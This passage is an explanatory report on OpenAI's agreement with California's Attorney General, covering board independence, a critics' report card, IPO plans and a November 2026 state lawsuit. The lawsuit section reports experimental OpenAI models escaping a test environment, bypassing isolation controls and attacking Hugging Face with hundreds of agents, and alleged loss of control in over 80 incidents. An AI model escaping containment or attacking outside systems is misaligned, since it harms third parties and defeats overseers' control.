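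The trial produced documents, and on May 6, before the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and review its governance. According to Economic Security Project, Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives led the coalition to question whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. Aguilar suggested that OpenAI might have withheld important facts from Bonta during the negotiations.

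That last accusation matters most legally. Neither side can end the MOU without the other's written consent, but Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Proof that it had left any out would give him grounds to reopen the deal. In its announcement, the coalition called the new evidence suggestive but did not identify any specific fact that OpenAI had concealed.

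OpenAI's preparations to go public made the question more urgent. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported the preliminary filing in June. In July, Aguilar and Bracy asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI disclosed its governance risks. They also wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in its response to their public records request.

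### Christiano's appointment and the report card

On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Not For Private Gain organizers had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, which was more than the terms required. California's text, however, calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on that board, which could mean that someone already in office had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware required only that two directors not serve on both boards, which Christiano's appointment clearly satisfied.

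Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published to mark the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It appears to be by EyesOnOpenAI, since it quotes the coalition's May letter as its own. Its most telling example is OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the MOU. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras, and OpenAI counts D'Angelo as an independent director. The contract may still have been a good one, but a board that certifies its own independence seems unlikely to reassure anyone.

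The report card is less reliable on safety. It states that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The MOU does not require this, though the nonprofit can demand reasonable help from the company free of charge. The report card also states that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but then dates the same closures to a period of roughly two years, which began before the agreement.

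### California's November lawsuit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) described an intrusion by about 700 AI agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was tightening its test environments and monitoring. Bonta sued on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27.

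In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta relies not on charity law but on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He could have used both laws against a company that had never been a charity. He is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any resulting profits, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. Xinhua's account of the requested relief does not include replacing the nonprofit's directors or moving its assets.

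Bonta's willingness to sue supports his promise to watch OpenAI closely, but the alleged facts suggest weaknesses in the agreement he negotiated. The safety committee's powers cover the development of models as well as their release, but according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, the committee could not have halted the test when it went wrong, because nobody at OpenAI knew. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, although it had promised his office "timely information about its operations" in the MOU.

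Both the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation are defendants, so any penalty against the foundation would presumably come out of charitable funds.
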